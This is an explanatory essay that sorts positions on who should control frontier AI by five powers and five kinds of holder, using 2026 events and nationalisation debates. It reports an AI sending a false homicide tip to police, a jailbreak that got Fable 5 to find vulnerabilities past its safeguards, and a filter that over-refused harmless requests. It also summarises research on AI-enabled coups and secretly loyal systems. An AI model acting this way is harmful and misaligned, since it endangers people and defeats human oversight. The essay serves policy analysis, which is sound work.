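# Who should control frontier AI: classifying positions by the holder they would trust

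## What the question asks, and the five powers it covers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, together with the projects that build them. At the end of 2026, a handful of companies hold it, most of them American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen were slightly behind in June, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The leading companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

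People disagree about who should hold power over frontier AI. Some would trust national governments, and others would trust the firms that build it, an international institution, a body with mixed membership, or the public. Still others would let nobody build the most advanced systems. The kind of holder a position favours is its locus of control, which can be used to classify positions even when they differ in vocabulary and politics.

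The firms already work under some government rules. The European Union adopted a binding AI Act in 2024. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that officials had considered making government approval mandatory. A clause in the final text, quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, rules out reading the order as a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. In September the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord. It covers internal evaluations,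 audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, all voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. By December, Congress had several bills in circulation but no agreement on what a law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Two other uses of the word "control" cause confusion. Psychologists, following Julian Rotter, use "locus of control" for a person's belief about whether events in their life depend on their own actions or on outside forces, which is unrelated to the question here. AI safety researchers use "control" for the technical problem of keeping an AI system obedient to humans, whoever they are. That problem bears on who should hold power, but it is a separate one. AP reports that Americans overwhelmingly want their government to prioritise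 keeping AI under human control, but that preference leaves open which humans should have it.

### Five kinds of holder, and nobody

The definitions are short, because most of the difficulty lies in the powers and not in the holders.

- National governments: a state exercises power through its executive, legislature, courts and agencies. The state may be a democracy or not.
- Private firms: the companies that build the systems decide for themselves, subject to their shareholders, founders or charters.
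- International institutions: states create a body by agreement and run it together. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, names the usual models, among them the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, and CERN, the European physics laboratory.
- Multistakeholder bodies: firms, governments, experts and civil society share decisions, and no government has the last word by right. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, is a familiar case.
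- Open communities: there is no central holder. Developers publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it.

The remaining answer is "no one". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligence. His reason is that many of the best-informed people say nobody could control it. If no holder could control the system, it hardly matters which holder is the most trustworthy. But even a ban gives somebody power, because an authority has to detect and stop violations. Under Sanders's proposal, that authority would be the US federal government. So a person can consistently answer "no one" about owning and operating superintelligence and "the state" about stopping it.

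### The five powers

"Control" covers at least five powers, which are easier to see in an ordinary product, such as a blood-pressure pill, than in AI. Shareholders own the company that makes the pill, along with its patent. The company's staff run the factory and decide what goes into each batch. Doctors and pharmacists decide which patients get the pill. A legislature and a medicines regulator write the rules on trials, purity and labelling, and a court can halt sales. Any of these could fairly be said to control the pill.

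The corresponding powers over an AI system are owning it, operating it, deciding who gets access, making the rules, and being able to stop it.

Owning covers the company's shares, the model weights and the data centres. It can be divided into rights to income and rights to vote. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a sovereign wealth fund, which might pay returns to citizens. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, place this among the competing answers to who should control the wealth from AI. That question is narrower than who should control AI, because a fund that collected dividends but cast no votes would not change who makes decisions about the systems.

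Operating means training the model, running it, and choosing its safeguards and pace of development. Chesterman finds that a few private companies hold this power, deciding what gets built, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when the public sees it.

Access is the choice of who may use a system and on what terms. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding holes in computer networks for general release, so it first gave access to only a few large technology and Wall Street companies, then announced 150 more organisations. Early in 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over whether a seller may set conditions on how a state uses what it buys. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not want the company's models used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

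Rule-making is the power to set standing requirements for every developer, such as tests before release or reports after an accident. Stopping is the power to end a training run or withdraw a system already in use. The same authority often holds both powers, but it doesn't have to. A regulator that writes rules may have no means of acting within an hour, which is why some members of Congress want certain AI companies to preserve a "kill switch".

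An episode in June 2026 showed publicly that several of these powers can be separated. On the evening of 12 June, days after launching two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

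The government had power over access to these models, though it never owned or ran them. That power was aimed at only some users, but in practice it worked as a power to stop. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyse and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, the President had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory approval.

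Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, divides these powers most broadly. He describes a company that would build AGI with shareholders from around the world, and writes that ownership and control of such a project make up "only half of the governance picture". The other half is the rules that governments impose on the sector. His best example is the arms industry, where the US government typically has no ownership stake in Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman but exerts more control over them than over most private companies. It is their main customer, grants the security clearances, places its own employees in their plants, restricts what they may share with foreigners, and can compel them to put its orders first. Looking only at who owns the shares would therefore miss most of what matters about who controls American weapons production.

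### Do the powers really come apart?

Matthew Barnett made a similar separation for a different purpose. People who forecast the course of AI often ask whether it will be "concentrated" or "distributed", and Barnett, in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, argues that the word has three senses:

1. Development: how few organisations make the leading models.
2. Service provision: how few organisations host the models and sell access to them.
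3. Control over use: how few people decide what the models actually do.

Development, services and control over use can each be concentrated to a different degree. A few developers might license their models to hundreds of hosts, or a few hosts might serve billions of customers who each use the systems for their own tasks. When Barnett wrote, he read the evidence as showing that development was becoming concentrated, services were probably consolidating, and control over use remained diffuse. Someone who says a few firms dominate AI and someone who says AI is in everybody's hands can therefore both be right, if the first means development and the second means use.

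A commenter on the post objected that Barnett's three senses form a chain of dependency. Whoever makes or hosts the model can cut everyone else off, and in a crisis probably would, so users have control only as long as the maker or host allows it. The objection applies equally to the five powers. If owners can always dismiss operators, and operators can always shut out users, then there is only one power, the owners', and everyone else acts with their permission.

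Barnett replies with the example of rented computers. Amazon owns its servers and would win a physical contest over any of them, but it lets customers run what they like because it depends on their revenue. Contracts and law can give customers further control, just as a bank hosts an account without being free to spend the money in it. He concedes that observers may misjudge a case, and that "real control" might turn out to have lain with a government all along, since it could always pass a law to nationalise AI developers or their frontier work. He considers this a factual error, not a flaw in the distinction.

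The events of June partly support both sides. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 as they wished, until they lost access in one evening. The commenter was right that control over use depends on the powers above it, but had a different power in mind. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving its customers, as Barnett's account of Amazon would predict, and a government that had neither developed nor hosted the model caused the shutdown. Owning a model therefore does not guarantee control over its use. It makes sense to treat the powers separately and ask, for each one, who exercises it on a normal day and who would prevail in a dispute.

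### Powers against holders at the end of 2026

Pairing each of the five powers with each of the five holders gives a grid of 25 cells. Researchers have divided the subject in more detail. Matthijs Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* covers work on key actors, from AI labs and chip suppliers to standard-setters and the media, and on the "levers" available to each. The simpler grid below is easier to fill in and to compare with what a person says they want.

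| | National governments | Private firms | International institutions | Multistakeholder bodies | Open communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | No publicly known frontier project; a US stake in OpenAI is only an idea | Nearly everything at the frontier | Nothing | Nothing | Copies of open-weight models |
| Operating | Customers and voluntary testers | Train and run the models, choose the safeguards | Nothing | Nothing | Anyone with the hardware can run open-weight models |
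| Deciding access | Occasional: US export controls and requests | The default decision | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody can withhold published weights |
| Making rules | Binding in the EU and some US states; largely voluntary at US federal level | Their own safety policies; the September accord | Almost entirely non-binding | Standards and advice | No common rule-maker |
| Stopping | Done once in effect, through export controls | Can withdraw their own hosted models | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody can recall published weights |

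The second column is full, and the third and fourth are nearly empty. Bostrom knew of no frontier project under a national government or an international body in June 2025, and Chesterman still placed the decisive choices inside private firms in October 2026. Chesterman points to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which states committed themselves to bring their own laws on digital technology into line with international law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

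The government column is the hardest to fill in because its entries change with the people in office. The Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025. Its successor declined to enforce them and moved to rescind the rule, but kept controls on advanced chips. The oversight that remains is not always voluntary. In June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. The President's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy, responded that firms must report such incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". VandeHei and Allen point out that Trump had endorsed a voluntary system only weeks before.

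*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs. These may soon become binding, which would add to the state's rule-making and stopping powers without changing ownership.

The entries in the last column depend on what firms choose to do. Open communities have models to run because developers such as DeepSeek publish them, and publication is irreversible. This makes the bottom-right cell different in kind from the blanks beside it. An international institution cannot stop a frontier model today because nobody has given it the authority. Once a model's weights are published, nobody could stop it even with that authority, short of going after every copy.

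### Two people who want the government in charge

Suppose two people both say that government should control AI. The first wants firms to keep owning and operating their systems, with something like a licensing office that tests each model before release and can refuse to approve it. The second wants a state laboratory, where public employees build the system on public machines and ministers decide who uses it. They agree about who should make the rules and who should be able to stop a system. They disagree completely about who should own and operate it, and partly about who should control access, since a licensed firm still picks its customers.

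Statements from a single company can favor government control over different powers, and filing them all under "trusts the government" would hide these differences. On the day of Trump's June order, OpenAI published a strategy paper arguing that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety. The Decoder reports that the paper asked for a federal agency to run mandatory tests of the most powerful models, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which concerns the licensing office. Earlier in the year, Altman had mused that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", a remark about the laboratory, quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. When Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) appeared in March, OpenAI was negotiating with the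 Pentagon over how the military might use its models, so the deference concerned access and terms of use.

Some people's proposals involve several of these powers. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the US Senate in November 2026, called for an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration to evaluate frontier models before release, and also supported a 50% public equity stake in the largest AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*. The agency involves rules and stopping, while the stake involves ownership and might also bring a say in operations, depending on its voting rights.

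The word "we" can also make a position vague. Chesterman counted more than 400 uses of it in Maas's 600-page book on the global governance of AI, many of them in sentences about what "we" ought to do. He objects that states and companies have different powers and may have little incentive to use them towards a common end, so a demand addressed to "we" is not directed at any one of them. A position such as "we must keep AI safe" does not identify who should hold control until its author specifies who "we" are.

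### Preference, forecast and strictness

Who should hold power is a question of preference, but it is often confused with a forecast of who will hold it, especially in discussions of nationalisation. The chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, warned in early 2026 that Silicon Valley would bring nationalisation on itself if it destroyed white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. His warning was both a forecast and a threat, and it doesn't show that he would welcome nationalisation. Altman's remark about a government project expresses a tentative preference, but when asked for a forecast he said "I obviously don't know".

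A person's preference and forecast can point in opposite directions. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on large-scale risks, wants Congress to act on AI and says so in the title of *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. After the November elections, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, which he expects to be pretty hard to reach at present levels of concern. That forecast should not count against his preference in classifying his view.

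Forecasts can legitimately shape preferences. Bostrom concedes that a project under an idealised United Nations would be more inclusive than the shareholder model he puts forward, but doubts that those now in power would ever agree to one. He prefers the best arrangement he thinks attainable. Another writer might prefer the best arrangement imaginable, and the two could then name different holders while agreeing about every value at stake. It is therefore worth finding out which kind of preference a person is expressing.

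A third matter is how strict the control is. A state laboratory racing a foreign rival might take more risks than a private firm under a strict regulator, even though people tend to hear "government control" as the strict option and "private control" as the lax one. In June, the White House and OpenAI both assumed that private firms would keep building frontier models, and both gave testing to a federal agency, but they differed over whether a developer could decline to be tested.

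Making a rule stricter or looser can also shift power from one holder to another. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI's proposal reflected business interests as well as real concern about safety, because mandatory review would favour large, well-funded companies and might keep cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. The proposal formally moves power from firms to the state, but it would also move some power from open communities to the biggest firms.

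Even the strictest demands don't settle who should control frontier AI. A group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in December 2026 to halt all frontier AI development. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. He wants nobody to build these systems for now, which resembles Sanders's "no one", and a national government to make the rules afterwards. His argument leaves open who should own and operate the systems once the pause ends.

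## National governments as the holder

People who would trust government with frontier AI may have in mind anything from a testing office to a state laboratory. Their positions differ in how many of the five powers the state would take. The table lists four of these positions, from the fewest powers to the most.

| | Powers the state takes | What changes in law | What changes in daily operation |
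|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and pre-release review | Making rules and stopping, with a veto over release | A statute makes release conditional on approval | Firms build and sell as before, but wait for government testers before a launch |
| Soft nationalisation | Strong influence over access and operation, sometimes with part ownership | Often very little, because contracts and existing security laws are enough | Managers clear large decisions with officials |
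| Joint public-private project | Deciding access and sharing in operation | A legislature funds the project and firms sign up to it | Company researchers work at secured sites towards aims that officials set |
| Full nationalisation | All five | A statute transfers ownership | Public employees train and run the models |

The boundaries between the rows are loose. A regulator who can refuse a release for any reason has a lot of influence over how a firm operates, and a government that owns half the shares might not interfere with the engineers' work. Much of what people called "nationalisation" in 2026 belongs in the two middle rows.

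### Licensing and pre-release review

Under licensing, a model that fails the agency's test stays off the market until its developer fixes it. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) compares this with the approval of new drugs, and would add independent audits and mandatory reports when a system causes harm.

Some of the firms that would need the licences support the idea. Anthropic wrote in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", and by October it was promoting a draft bill. Under the bill, as the journalist Ackerman (2026) describes it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing $1 billion of damage. Ackerman takes this to mean that Anthropic would let an AI model kill up to 50 people, which is uncharitable,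 since a threshold for blocking a release doesn't by itself make smaller harms lawful. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and here a company that the law would regulate has proposed it.

The United States had voluntary pre-release testing in 2026. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump disliked "certain aspects" of the order, and that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called him.

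The order Trump signed on 2 June gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. As Taft explains, the officials also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the test is classified, a developer may not know the exact threshold until officials disclose it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but backed by considerable institutional machinery. A commentator in CPO Magazine counters that the order brought more national-security agencies into the testing but gave none of them new legal authority.

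### The export-control order of June 2026

Ten days after the signing, the government used an authority it already had. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic received the directive barring foreign nationals from that model and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says everybody lost access because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

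Customers had a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might breach the controls without anyone logging in to Anthropic's site. If the company's internal software passed requests on to Fable 5, a foreign employee's use of that software in an American office could count as an export.

Anthropic complied but disputed the government's reasons. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. When it tried Amazon's technique on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also reports that CAISI tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government has not published a comparable account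 of its reasons.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Four days later it lifted the remaining controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised to give designated officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to lend staff to the testers, and to set aside computing power for government research.

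The government had used the strongest power a licensing office would have, but without a published standard or, on Anthropic's account, detailed written reasons. A defender of the order could answer that Congress had passed no licensing law, and that officials who fear a cyberweapon can't wait for one. The episode is still awkward for supporters of licensing, because it shows that the state can stop a model quickly but can do so on evidence that might not have been sufficient under a licensing law.

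The threat remained after the order ended. According to Baran (2026), the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose licence requirements if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations or if circumstances changed. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and that investors would have to consider the risk that officials would switch its models off again. A company in that position may agree to "voluntary" testing for reasons that have little to do with the test's merits.

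### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation occurs when a government gains this kind of hold over a firm without buying it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists the usual means: equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls, allocation of computing power, and vetoes on security grounds. He argues that, by this definition, the nationalisation of AI has already begun. India's government, for example, may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading developer that has had public support.

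The U.S. government had already acquired shares in companies in other industries. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), the Trump administration converted grants it had promised to the chip maker Intel into a stake of roughly 10% in the company. It also obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it unusual power over that company's operations.

Kalash favours governments holding small non-voting stakes in AI companies and paying the returns into a public fund. He thinks the companies would benefit too, because sharing the profits might reduce the public's distrust of them. Such stakes would give governments income but no say in the companies' decisions, so the proposal is more a way to share wealth than to control AI.

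Senator Sanders wants the government to have votes as well as a financial stake. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The government would get voting shares, board seats, and the power to "block decisions" that it considered bad for citizens. He took the idea from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. According to Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms*, they left the rate open but wanted it high enough to give the public an adequate voice in corporate decisions. With exactly half the votes, the government could block almost anything but would need support from other shareholders to start anything. Sanders would also ban superintelligence, which these companies are trying to build, so he does not want anyone, including the government,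 to hold it.

The reactions did not follow party lines. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that Sacks warned against nationalisation, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes. Reason opposes both versions of state ownership, which it says the right defends as national security and the left as democracy.

The left was divided too. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further than Sanders. It reasons that if executives are right that their products will destroy a large share of livelihoods, they can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that employers want AI because it cheapens labour and concentrates power, and that a change of owner would not change this. This is a strong objection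 to a fund that simply collects dividends. It is weaker against a government that uses its votes to change what the companies build, though a government might not want to do so.

### A joint project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for a joint project in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He expected that by 2026 or 2027 people in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a government-led programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, published by Faster, Please!, summarises his proposal as a voluntary consortium of the leading labs and cloud companies, orchestrated by the US government.

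Under such a plan, the firms' shareholders could keep their shares and their researchers would go on doing the technical work, but the plan would change who directs that work and who may use the result. Sam Altman suggested something similar when he remarked that AGI might be better as a government project, though he gave no detail.

Aschenbrenner's essay is both a forecast and a recommendation. It predicted fairly well that officials and executives would discuss government control, as they did in 2026, but at the end of that year no such project was yet publicly known. Companies' participation may also not be entirely voluntary. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business. A firm invited to join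 the consortium would know that the government could turn to that law if it declined.

### Full nationalisation

Ackerman, who usually writes about national security, wants the state to take full ownership of the companies. He argues that outsiders cannot see what happens inside the labs, and that insiders make alarming statements. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had left the company and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Ackerman allows that such warnings may be meant to inflate share prices before the companies go public. In his view, the executives are either building something that could cause human extinction or committing fraud, and they shouldn't be in charge in either case.

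The two possibilities call for different remedies. If the danger is real, there is an argument for taking the systems away from private owners, although the state would then have to decide whether to run them at all. If the danger is mostly salesmanship, the usual response is prosecution, and a government that seized the companies would acquire overvalued businesses.

Many readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he said the owners should get nothing. One reader had told him about the large sums France paid for the firms it nationalised in the 1980s, and he had not expected people to have that model in mind. He calls the matter a "sovereignty question" and names the Defense Production Act as the legal means.

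American law makes this harder than Ackerman suggests. The Act lets a president direct orders and supplies, but not take ownership. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Fifth Amendment also requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. His proposal would almost certainly need a new statute, and the owners would have a strong claim to compensation.

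Other supporters attach conditions. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) would have the state nationalize the two companies if investors abandon them. (Nathan Sanders is not the senator, whose stock fund he and Schneier reject.) They point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to be more responsible than the existing companies, but then faced the same market incentives.

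In Singapore, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna replied in July by asking "nationalise what, exactly, and how much?" He separates AI into frontier models, the chips and data centres they run on, and the thousands of applications that other companies build with the models. The case for state control concerns catastrophic misuse, so it applies to the frontier models and hardly at all to a delivery company's chatbot. He says Taiwan can manage the risks from advanced chips through export controls and testing standards without nationalising TSMC, which makes most of them.

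Khanna expects public ownership to produce slower and less capable AI, even at the frontier, because officials are rewarded for caution rather than experiment. The libertarian-leaning R Street Institute has made the same objection at greater length. But someone who thinks the companies are moving too fast may regard slower AI as a reason to nationalise them.

### Why give it to the state?

The argument from democratic authority is that frontier AI will affect nearly everybody's work and safety, and people who hold that much power should answer to those it affects. Voters can remove a government, whereas executives answer to boards and shareholders. Proponents conclude that a government should control frontier AI.

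This supports state power to make rules and to stop a system. The case for state ownership needs another premise, and Baig and Annett supply one. In Khanna's summary, they argue that a few firms may come to run the systems on which whole economies depend, and that wealth on this scale turns into political power. A rich enough firm can influence its regulators. Public ownership would prevent this by keeping the wealth out of private hands, whereas a licensing office would always be exposed to such influence.

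Baig and Annett also argue from fairness. Public money paid for decades of the research behind modern AI, and the public wrote much of the text that companies train their models on. Reason answers that influence does not create ownership, and that every inventor has drawn on earlier inventions. Even if Baig and Annett are right, they have shown only that the public deserves some of the returns, which a tax would provide without giving officials any say over the models.

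Voters can also remove only their own government. The American order in June targeted foreign nationals, who had no vote in the United States. Khanna writes from Singapore, which builds no frontier models, and says its interest is in seeing that AI owned by others is governed well. For Singapore, "government control of AI" might in practice mean control by the United States.

Another argument for government control is that states can better protect models from theft. A trained model's weights are files, and a spy who copies them has the model permanently. Aschenbrenner thought private companies could not protect their weights against a determined foreign intelligence service, whereas a state has secure buildings, security clearances and counter-espionage agencies. On this view, the state has to be involved in operating the systems because it can't protect them without supervising them.

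The state can get most of this protection without owning its contractors, as it does in the arms industry. There is also some reason to doubt that government networks are safer. In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, quotes the head of the NSA as confirming that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. If that is accurate, moving the weights onto a government network would not by itself keep them from anyone with a comparable model.

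Military advantage gives the state a further claim. If AI can find weaknesses in an enemy's networks or help design weapons, defence planners will not want a private company to decide whether they may use it. Hindustan Times' *AI wars* predicts that this will be hard on the labs, because they lose the money if their bets on superintelligence fail, and Washington may insist on a monopoly if they succeed. The military argument is a good reason to give the state access to AI but a poor reason to expect caution, because the same planners want to be ahead of China, and a state that took over the labs for that reason might well run them faster.

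### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Baig and Annett compare AI to nuclear technology, which can power a city or destroy one. They say that states everywhere control nuclear technology, and treaties govern it, because of this double use. AI is dangerous in a similar way, so perhaps states should control it too.

Khanna replies that uranium is a physical substance, so guards can fence off a reactor and inspectors can check whether anyone has diverted fuel to weapons. He says AI consists of code and know-how, much of which nobody can now contain because it has already spread across universities, open repositories, borders and millions of laptops.

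Miotti's article offers an answer to this, although it argues for an international ban on superintelligence rather than for nationalisation. Training the most advanced models takes an industrial process that is easy to see, even though the models themselves are code. TSMC makes nearly all of the best chips, the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs, and the American firm Nvidia dominates chip design. The data centres use as much electricity as small cities, and researchers have tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite images. Miotti concedes that this may not last, because better algorithms and smaller chips could, within a few years, shrink the necessary equipment to a size that nobody can monitor.

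Khanna and Miotti describe different stages of a model's life. A state can plausibly supervise the training of the next frontier system because it can locate the building where the training happens, but it can do very little about a model whose weights are already public. The comparison with uranium therefore works best for new systems, and Khanna concedes that it has some force for frontier models.

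The comparison between AI and nuclear technology supports less state ownership than its users tend to assume. In the United States, the government owns the warheads, but private companies own and run most of the power reactors under licences from a federal commission. Anyone making the comparison therefore has to say whether they mean warheads or reactors. If frontier models resemble reactors, the comparison supports licensing private companies rather than state ownership.

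For Miotti, the deeper difference is that a nuclear weapon does nothing until a person decides to use it, whereas a superintelligent system could pursue aims of its own. Transferring the labs to a ministry would not change that, and those who accept the premise usually trust no one to control such a system.

### Could the state escape its own checks?

The most serious objection to giving frontier AI to the state is that a government could stop depending on the people who restrain it. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI systems more capable than humans could do this work instead. A very small group, or even one person, might then seize power without persuading many others to go along.

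*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways such a coup might happen. Somebody could subvert an existing army that relies on AI. A private group could build an AI-controlled force. Or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power, perhaps without any moment that looked like a coup. All three would be harder to detect if AI systems had secret loyalties, meaning that a developer had trained them to serve one person while they appeared to serve an institution.

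State control matters most to the risk that Davidson and colleagues call exclusive access, in which senior officials might have superhuman help with strategy, persuasion, weapons and hacking while their opponents had none. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* applies this worry to a current model. It argues that once armies rely widely on fully autonomous weapons, an actor with a great enough advantage in hacking could disable some of them and take over others at the same time, and so decide a constitutional crisis. No army relies on such weapons to that extent today, and no one has carried out a coup of this kind. The danger is an inference about future systems, and it is greater if those systems replace soldiers and civil servants quickly.

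A defender of state control can reply that the alternative is worse. A private army is one of the three routes, and a chief executive with exclusive access to superintelligence would face no elections and few of the constitutional limits on a president. Aschenbrenner similarly argued that a constitutional chain of command was safer than the judgment of a company's boss. This reply has considerable merit. But courts and elections restrain a president partly because soldiers and officials refuse unlawful orders, and the argument it answers is that AI could make their refusal irrelevant. The reply therefore assumes that courts and elections would still have people to rely on.

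Safeguards are a better answer. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share access among several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Sharing access could mean giving a legislature or an opposition party systems as good as the president's.

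Some of these safeguards would work in a state laboratory, with outside auditors and a law on permitted uses. But a state would find it difficult to buy from several independent suppliers if it had merged them all into one. The coup objection is therefore strongest against full nationalisation and a single joint project, where the same leaders could command both the models and the army. It is much weaker against licensing. A president could corruptly use a licensing office to favour friendly companies, and this would do damage, but several firms would still operate the systems.

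### Which part of the state?

A state contains several possible holders, although the discussion so far has treated it as one. The president, the legislature, the armed forces and regional governments hold different powers and often disagree, so a person may trust one of them and fear another.

In 2026 most US government action on frontier AI came from the executive branch. The Commerce Department issued and withdrew the June directive without a vote in Congress. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", a priority that is in tension with stopping a risky model.

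The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. It had 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and what the federal government should do about them. Under its charter, it also reviews how the government hears about breaches and other incidents, and recommends ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* says that the administration has not presented the Force as a conventional regulator. Its main job is therefore coordination, although in the same month it insisted that companies must report incidents.

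Senator Mark Warner wants the NSA to lead the evaluation of frontier models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The NSA is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department and does much of its work in secret. Someone who supports licensing for public accountability might prefer a civilian office that publishes its results, even though both would count as the state.

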